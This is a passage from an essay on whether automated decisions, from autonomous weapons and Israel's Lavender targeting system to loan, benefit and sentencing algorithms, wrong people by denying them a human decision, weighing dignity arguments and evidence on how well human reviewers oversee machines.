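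Brehm is more persuasive about force that is not meant to kill. In 2004 the US Air Force demonstrated a robot called Scout, which found an intruder near a flight line and disabled him with pepper spray after he ignored commands from its controller. Diplomats in Geneva discuss only "lethal" autonomous weapons, so their talks might not cover an autonomous version of Scout. Brehm objects that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it and on whom, and that tear gas grenades have killed people. Even stopping a person at a fence may violate his freedom of movement. She concludes that people must keep essentially the same control over a sentry robot whatever it fires.

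This makes it harder to treat killing as a special case. If the intruder is a frightened teenager who doesn't understand the order to halt, he has a claim to have somebody notice this before the robot sprays him. He would have the same claim, only more urgently, if the robot had a machine gun.

A right to human review is hard to extend to weapons because someone who has been killed cannot ask for a review. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes lets people challenge secret surveillance without proving that they have been watched, provided that the law puts them at risk and they have no effective remedy in their own country. Brehm argues that anyone within range of an autonomous weapon who might match its target profile should similarly be able to challenge its deployment. Villagers living beside an automated border gun might well use this right. But an infantryman is unlikely to sue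 the opposing army, and if he did, the judges would review the rule the weapon follows rather than his own case.

### Digital dehumanisation

The Stop Killer Robots campaign uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for what the loan applicant and the soldier are supposed to have in common. *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) defines it as a process in which people are "reduced to data" that others then use for decisions or actions that harm them. The campaign describes a scale of harms with autonomous weapons at the severe end. The scale also includes unfair grades from an algorithm, lost mortgages, lost benefits, and wrongful arrests after faulty face matches.

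The scale is a version of the reduction objection that takes account of the stakes. It does not imply that cash machines are wrong, because the campaign accepts that digitising information about people is "not always problematic". But it measures harm, and most of the examples below weapons on the scale are mistakes or cases of bias. If the wrong lies in reducing people to data, a student who gets a correct grade has suffered it too, since that grade is as much a product of data as an unfair one. If the wrong lies in the harm instead, a lawful target killed by a perfect weapon has suffered no more than he would have from a human sniper.

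The definition also covers only decisions that go against someone, as the American laws on health insurance do. On this account, processing someone as data does not by itself dehumanise her.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) is clearer about mistakes. It holds that the wrong lies in the process, so autonomous weapons would violate dignity even if they never erred. Its argument about reducing people to data points follows Heyns's, but it adds that a machine cannot take account of a person's background, motives or beliefs. Soldiers can rarely do this either, because they seldom know any of these things about the men they shoot.

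Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those without meaningful human control and those that target people. The second ban seems Kantian because it distinguishes persons from things. A machine could still shoot down an incoming rocket, under regulations to keep people in control, but it could not select a human being by weight, heat or sound. However, a weapon that recognises only tanks would still kill the crew inside, and it would not have reduced them to data points, because it has no data about them. It is hard to see why killing people without detecting them should be more respectful than detecting them first.

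Catholic teaching has connected weapons with civilian decisions more directly. Human Rights Watch quotes Pope Francis's December 2023 message on AI and peace, in which he wrote that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible and called for human oversight of them. In the same message he refused to identify a person's uniqueness with a set of data, and urged caution about letting algorithms judge people by their past. *Antiqua et nova*, a note two Vatican departments published in January 2025, repeats both ideas, applying the second to "social scoring", the practice of rating people by their behaviour or history. It also repeats Francis's call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

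The Catholic writers base dignity on God's creation of human beings in his image, not on rational agency, but their reason for distrusting algorithmic judgement does not depend on theology. They argue that treating a person's record as the whole truth about him denies that he can change. This is a strong objection to a parole score, but it applies less well to a rifleman, whom the enemy attacks for what he is doing now.

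Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. "Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development" (Catholic World News, October 2026) reports that he told scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. These categories cover sentencing a burglar as well as killing a soldier, but not deciding a housing claim, unless losing a home counts as a threat to life.

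### Knowing too much and knowing too little

Privacy campaigners ask where the data for weapons come from. Privacy International argues that developers need vast quantities of personal data to train, test and use autonomous weapons, and that because of the defence exclusions they work in a "regulatory vacuum". It cites the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The Ukrainian authorities have used the company's software to identify Russian soldiers by matching battlefield photographs with social media profiles. Privacy International warns that developers could use anyone's holiday pictures to help build a weapon without that person's knowledge.

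"Vacuum" is too strong, because the human right to privacy applies in wartime even where data protection laws do not. Human Rights Watch invokes that right to argue that the mass surveillance behind such weapons is neither necessary nor proportionate. It argues in part that collecting the data cannot serve a legitimate aim if the weapon would violate other rights, including dignity. That may be so, but the privacy argument then depends partly on the dignity argument and cannot be used to prove it.

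People who will never be targets can also have a privacy complaint. Suppose a woman in Vienna posts pictures of her family, and a company uses them to train a weapon to recognise faces. The company has used her for a purpose she never accepted, which is close to treating her as a mere means. But she would have the same complaint if the software only helped human snipers recognise their targets, so her complaint is not about who or what decides to fire.

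Protecting the target's privacy conflicts with respecting his dignity. A privacy lawyer objects that the weapon's users know too much about him, whereas Heyns objects that the weapon treats him as indistinguishable from anyone else in range. A weapon that fires at any warm, man-sized shape in a trench may use no personal data in the legal sense, because personal data must relate to an identified or identifiable person. Such a weapon intrudes very little on his privacy, but it is an extremely clear case of reduction. An army that wanted its weapon to respond to him as an individual would need a great deal of surveillance to find out his name, his history and perhaps his opinions of the war.

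Human Rights Watch sees the same tension for people with disabilities. A weapon might mistake a cane for a gun, and more data could reduce such errors, but gathering it could mean watching disabled people more closely. Privacy International doubts that more data would improve accuracy, since larger datasets also contain more noise and bias. That is a fair warning about real systems, but the conflict would remain even with flawless data, because people would still have to give up some privacy to be treated as individuals.

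Privacy International wants states to stop using national security as a blanket excuse, and to show that any processing of data for these weapons is lawful, necessary, proportionate and subject to independent oversight. These requirements would bring defence close to the model of Convention 108+. They would give protection, perhaps good protection, to civilians whose phones and faces an army monitors. They would do much less for a soldier whom a weapon has correctly identified, because an army can usually show that it needs to know where enemy soldiers are.

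### The freedom to hold fire

Yuval Shany has argued both for a right to a human decision and for human control over weapons. He and Shereshevsky base the argument about weapons on the soldier's freedom to hold fire, which has nothing to do with data, rather than on the right to a human decision.

Shany and Shereshevsky use data protection only as a legal precedent. The law of war contains very little about privacy, so some lawyers now look to human rights law for rules on personal data, even during armed conflict. Shany and Shereshevsky propose the same solution for dignity. They argue that the law of war neither requires nor rejects human control over weapons, which leaves room for human rights law to require it. They admit that states may not accept this, and that courts and human rights bodies have almost never applied human rights law to the choice of targets in combat.

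Their moral argument also gives a different account of dignity. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as part author of his own life, and add that a dignified life includes the sense that nobody's story is already written. An enemy soldier can hope that the man aiming at him will change his mind. Giving an autonomous weapon better data or making it explain itself would not restore that hope, since an explanation would only tell the soldier why he was going to die.

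Article 22 gives people an opportunity to argue, but the half-dressed soldier in Orwell's story survived without arguing anything. A loan applicant may contest a refusal and put her point of view. If a bank employee then applies the bank's rules carefully and refuses her again, she has received everything the law promises. She may hope that the employee will take a chance on her, but she has no right to have her case decided by someone who might.

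The freedom to hold back also exists outside war. A police officer may let a shoplifter go with a warning, and an Australian official may waive a genuine debt. By Shany and Shereshevsky's reasoning, something is lost if a machine uses its full powers every time. Their argument therefore extends to many uses of official power, but not to refusing a benefit that the official has no power to grant.

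They give too much weight to an open future, which they value even when a soldier holds fire on a whim. A weapon that spared one target in twenty at random would also keep the outcome open until the last moment, but it would be no more merciful than a sentencing program that spared defendants the same way. If a human whim is worth more than a random number, it must be because a person has chosen to spare someone, so the argument depends after all on an idea like recognition. Their objection that a machine's restraint would be programmed does not explain the difference, because a truly random weapon's program would not determine which targets it spared.

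### What states have written down

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva often hear about dignity, and Privacy International lists loss of dignity and digital dehumanisation among the concerns that have dominated the debate. Yet none of the eleven guiding principles the diplomats agreed on in 2019 mentions dignity. One principle is that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. Another requires accountability, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control". Shany and Shereshevsky see a vague allusion to meaningful human control in these two principles, but report that agreement on the idea itself has been elusive.

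By 2025 the negotiators were discussing "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Privacy International, drawing on the chair's summary of that year's first session, says this control is meant to ensure that armies follow international law, in particular the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. One proposal would prevent a weapon from changing the limits on its choice of targets without human control and judgement.

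This justifies human judgement as a means of obeying the law, much as the GDPR's drafters justified the right to a human decision mainly as a protection against errors and discrimination. If a machine obeyed the law more reliably than soldiers do, that reason for human judgement would weaken, but the Kantian reason would not. The drafting may reflect diplomacy more than philosophy, because the talks proceed by consensus, and governments that disagree about whether a machine can insult anyone can still agree that armies should obey the law.

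The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, went further in 2019. It wrote that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, and advised states not to use them in war or peace without first establishing that their use respects that right. Human Rights Watch reports that the committee was stricter about protests, where it said the police must never use fully autonomous weapons. This stricter rule fits Brehm's view that the police owe people more individual attention than an opposing army does.

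In June 2026 states also held informal exchanges on military AI more broadly, including systems that recommend targets to human officers. Human Rights Watch asked them to ensure that no system used in targeting relies on data gathered in violation of human rights. Such a rule would apply part of data protection law to targeting, and states could adopt it without deciding whether a soldier has a right to a human decision. It would still allow a weapon to select and fire on him if the army had obtained its data properly.

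## Would putting a human in the process answer the objection?

A common response to worries about automated decisions is to have a person approve them. According to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Such policies seem to answer the Kantian objection, because in every version, the objection is that a person should have done something that no person did. Whether the policies succeed depends on what the person should have done.

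### What the reviewer has to do

The discretion version requires a person with the authority to depart from the machine's output and enough time to ask whether the rule fits the case. She can do this after the event if the burden is reversible. An official who restores the housing claimant's benefit with arrears two weeks after a computer refused it has given him his hearing, provided that his landlord has not evicted him in the meantime. Death is irreversible, so the targeted soldier needs somebody who can refuse before the missile lands.

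Heyns's reduction version of the objection requires a reviewer who knows something about the person beyond the data, or is free to find out more. A reviewer who sees only a score and the facts behind it has no more information about the person than the machine had.

The recognition version is stricter about when a person must be involved, because it concerns the attitude with which someone imposes the burden. A later review by a person is a new decision and doesn't change how the first one was made. A benefits office can avoid this problem by treating the computer's refusal as a draft that has no effect until an official confirms it. An army can do the same only by having someone consider the target before the attack.

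On the reasons version, the reviewer must make the decision her own by approving it for the reasons that justify it, much as Susienka wants judges to bear the moral weight of their decisions. She can still rely on a machine. An officer who attacks on a scout's report attacks because the man is an enemy fighter, even though the scout supplied that fact, and she could rely on a machine for it if she had good grounds to trust the machine. But a judge who simply adopts a program's sentence for a burglar has formed no view of what the burglar deserves. It is easier to rely on others for facts than for moral judgements, so a machine's advice threatens the officer's reasons less than the judge's.

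A signature alone meets none of these requirements. The person who signs must have had a real chance to use her capacity to act for moral reasons on this decision. Skerker and colleagues think that capacity matters even when nobody exercises it. But if having it were enough, an army could answer their objection by seating a thoughtful officer beside the machine and giving her no information about the decision.

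One practical test is whether the reviewer could justify the decision without mentioning the machine. The official who confirms the refusal of the housing claim can do this easily, because the claimant's income is above the limit. The European Court of Justice used a rougher version of the same idea in the SCHUFA case when it asked whether a lender draws strongly on a score.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal review concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli army has used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024) draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks of the war the army let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a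 man. The officers said they knew that about 10 per cent of the marks were errors.

Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who have published a legal analysis of the system, explain its scoring in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The system compares data about everyone in Gaza, such as phone locations, payments and family ties, with data about a small number of confirmed militants. It scores each person from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble those militants. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), officers set the score above which a person can become a target.

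Lavender fires nothing, so it is not an autonomous weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports Israel's claim that a human operator must approve every lethal action. But at 20 seconds a name, approving the whole list would have taken

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours,

or about five weeks' work for one officer. If the error rate held throughout, some 3,700 of the names were mistakes, and a check of the target's sex would have caught few of them. One source quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Before the war, several officers would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign off.

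The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement published in The Guardian (*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024), it said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. Abraham and Rachel Szor interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers for a documentary they released in September 2026 (Abraham and Szor 2026, *‘NAZA’*). The military replied that the film was full of factual errors and again denied having let AI select targets (Ben Kimon 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*).

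A February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, counts strongly against the denial. It described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The claim about directives is more credible and is compatible with the officers' testimony. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant". An army's directives can require independent checks even when commanders who shout for more targets leave no time for them. Outsiders cannot determine how often that happened. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

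Suppose the testimony is accurate and a man on the list really was a fighter. The officer who approved his death knew that he was male and that a program had marked him, but not what he had done, so her approval would not satisfy any version of the objection. The officers also said that the army preferred to bomb such men at home, usually at night with their families around them. That is a far graver charge than careless review. It concerns what people chose to do, and more thorough checks on the man's identity would not have made that choice acceptable.

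### Polish job centres

A civilian case from Poland shows that a reviewer can know the person being assessed and still add very little. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person, entered the answers, and could change the result. "Profiling the Unemployed in Poland" (Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, 2015) found that clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. They had little time, worried about their supervisors' reaction, and tended to assume that the computer was objective. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

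The clerks sat across a desk from the people they were classifying, so they knew much more about them than an analyst with a name on a screen. They also had a formal right to refuse. But most of them apparently did not make a decision of their own. The consequences were also much smaller than in Gaza, and a later official could put somebody in a different profile.

However, a low override rate doesn't prove that review is nominal. If the computer had chosen the right profile 99 times in 100, conscientious clerks would also have changed about one in a hundred. The clerks' reasons for agreeing are better evidence than how often they agreed. Not all reviewers defer, either. The Malaysian judges in the sentencing pilot often departed from the program's recommendation, perhaps because a judge has more independence than a clerk and expects to give reasons in public.

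### How well people review machines

Green concluded from the research available by 2021 that people cannot oversee algorithms in the way these policies require. Later experiments mostly support him. In "No Thoughts Just AI" (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates using simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one racial group. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose the groups equally often. When the recommendations favoured a group, participants chose its candidates up to 90 per cent of the time.

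People also defer when lives seem to be at stake. In "Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill" (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then gave an opinion that was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The participants were not soldiers and the strikes were simulated, but the researchers had first shown them pictures of children and of the destruction that drone strikes cause, to make them take the task seriously.

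Overriding an algorithm does not reliably improve decisions. In "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of that group did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked and reacted less to shocking details.

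A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues report in "Does AI help humans make better decisions?" (2025) that showing judges a risk score did not make their bail decisions detectably more accurate. But the judges did better than the algorithm would have done alone, whether or not they saw the score. So whether a human improves on a machine depends on which human and which machine, and a policy that only requires a human does not specify either.

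Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases an expert abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. A time limit did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Reviewers outside the laboratory may have hundreds of cases to get through. According to Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Green gave tight schedules as one reason why human oversight fails.

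Giving the reviewer more time would not be enough by itself. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez 2025) compares AI advice with a medical scanner. A radiologist who sees that a patient has stopped holding his breath knows that the image will be unreliable. AI systems rarely provide such warnings, so a reviewer has only a general idea of how accurate the system is and cannot tell which outputs to doubt. Her skill may also decline. The paper cites financial professionals who said they knew less about their customers as they relied more on AI.

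Most of this research is about catching mistakes, whereas the Kantian objection applies even to correct decisions. The research is still relevant, because a reviewer who approves a correct output has not really judged it if she would have approved a wrong one just as readily.

### Slow or hidden

A human reviewer who exercises judgement makes the process slower and less consistent, but one who doesn't leaves whatever was wrong with the automated decision uncorrected and harder to see.

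According to Abraham, the commander of Unit 8200 complained in a 2021 book of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Proper review would restore that bottleneck, and a system designed to remove it would lose much of its purpose. If two officers and a lawyer had each spent an hour on every one of Lavender's 37,000 names, the review would have taken 111,000 working hours, or a year of full-time work for about 55 people. An army that could not spare those people would have had to attack far fewer targets.

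A defender of the objection can accept that delay, and would probably welcome it. It is harder to accept in a benefits office, where people entitled to housing support may get it months late if an official has to read every file closely. In court, the drawback is the inconsistency between judges that Thomsen's program was meant to remove.

The other side of the dilemma is less visible. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions, each of which the army could defend in law. When officers approve targets in seconds, he writes, we learn very little about who is dying or why from knowing that a human signed off. He is a fierce critic of the war, but one can accept this point without sharing his view of Israel's aims. Green similarly argues that oversight policies create a false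 sense of security and help governments justify using flawed algorithms. A loan applicant can also lose her legal protection if a court wrongly takes a human signature as evidence that the decision was not solely automated.

The reviewer may also be harmed, by taking the blame when the system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system he barely controlled. The operator takes the blame and shields the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and shields the driver. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that they should have left running, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the tank. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.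 Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

On a Kantian view, an employer who puts someone in a post mainly so that she can take the blame for decisions she had no real chance to make is using her as a mere means. She then has a complaint when she signs a decision, as does the person it affects.

Elish's examples are accidents, though, and people seldom look for somebody to blame when a decision was correct. Heyns thought that even a lawful killing should weigh on someone's conscience. A nominal reviewer might satisfy him if the killings she approved troubled her. But one of the Lavender sources said that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier". If others feel as he did, a human signature may ease everyone's conscience and leave no one troubled by the killing.

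Organisations can ease the dilemma by sending only some cases to people. Buijsman and colleagues recommend carefully dividing roles between human and machine, warning users when an output may be unreliable, and slowing them down enough to make them think. A benefits office could let a computer check incomes so that an official can spend an hour on a claimant who may have misread a form. Somebody must still decide which cases need that hour, and the Dutch childcare scandal showed how easily officials can overlook a need for judgement.

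### Responsibility for the whole system

Perhaps nobody needs to judge each case if people take responsibility for the system by choosing its rule, testing it before use, auditing its results and answering for its failures. Green favours a public form of this, which he calls institutional oversight. A government agency would have to show that using an algorithm was appropriate, and provide evidence that any human review it planned would work. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it. This would probably prevent more harm than requiring someone to sign each decision, because it directs attention to choices that people can control. The choice of threshold for Lavender, for example, affected thousands of people at once.

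Good design can answer the discretion version of the objection for many civilian decisions. Designers cannot foresee every exception, but they can make it easy for a claimant to report one and reach an official who can act on it. An audit may later show that the system keeps missing the same kind of exception. These measures do not help a soldier who drops his rifle in a way the designers did not anticipate.

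On the reasons version of the objection, designers' reasons may cover killing in war better than they cover sentencing. Legislators who set an income limit can have good reasons for it, and those reasons apply to every claimant above the limit. Much the same may be true in war, where shooting an enemy soldier is usually justified just because he is one and has not surrendered. If the designers of a weapon care about that justification and build the weapon to follow it, their reasons cover each correct killing about as well as the legislators' reasons cover each correct refusal. Purves and colleagues would reply that someone must act for those reasons when selecting the particular soldier. Sentencing is harder to justify this way, because the burglar's 24 months depend on what she did, and the designers of a sentencing algorithm knew nothing about it.

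On the recognition version of the objection, responsibility for the system is not enough when imposing a burden on someone requires relating to that person. The designers of a hiring model can show applicants some respect in advance, but the designers of a weapon have no relation to the particular soldier it targets three years later. As Sparrow saw, the difficulty is that someone who lays a mine has no relation to its victim either.

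Responsible design answers the reduction version of the objection least well. Careful designers of an autonomous weapon would still be deciding in advance about a whole category of people, which is what Heyns objects to. Auditing does not help, because an auditor looks at error rates across thousands of people and so pays even less attention to individuals than the machine's operators do.

An auditor could instead read a random sample of complete files. Suppose a court lets a program set sentences, and a retired judge studies one case in fifty as closely as if she were passing sentence herself. If she finds a mistake, the court corrects it and checks for similar ones. Her work also helps the other forty-nine offenders, because it makes the program more accurate and its designers more careful. But if the burglar is one of the forty-nine, no person has decided that she deserves two years, and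 the court can tell her only that someone studied another offender's case.
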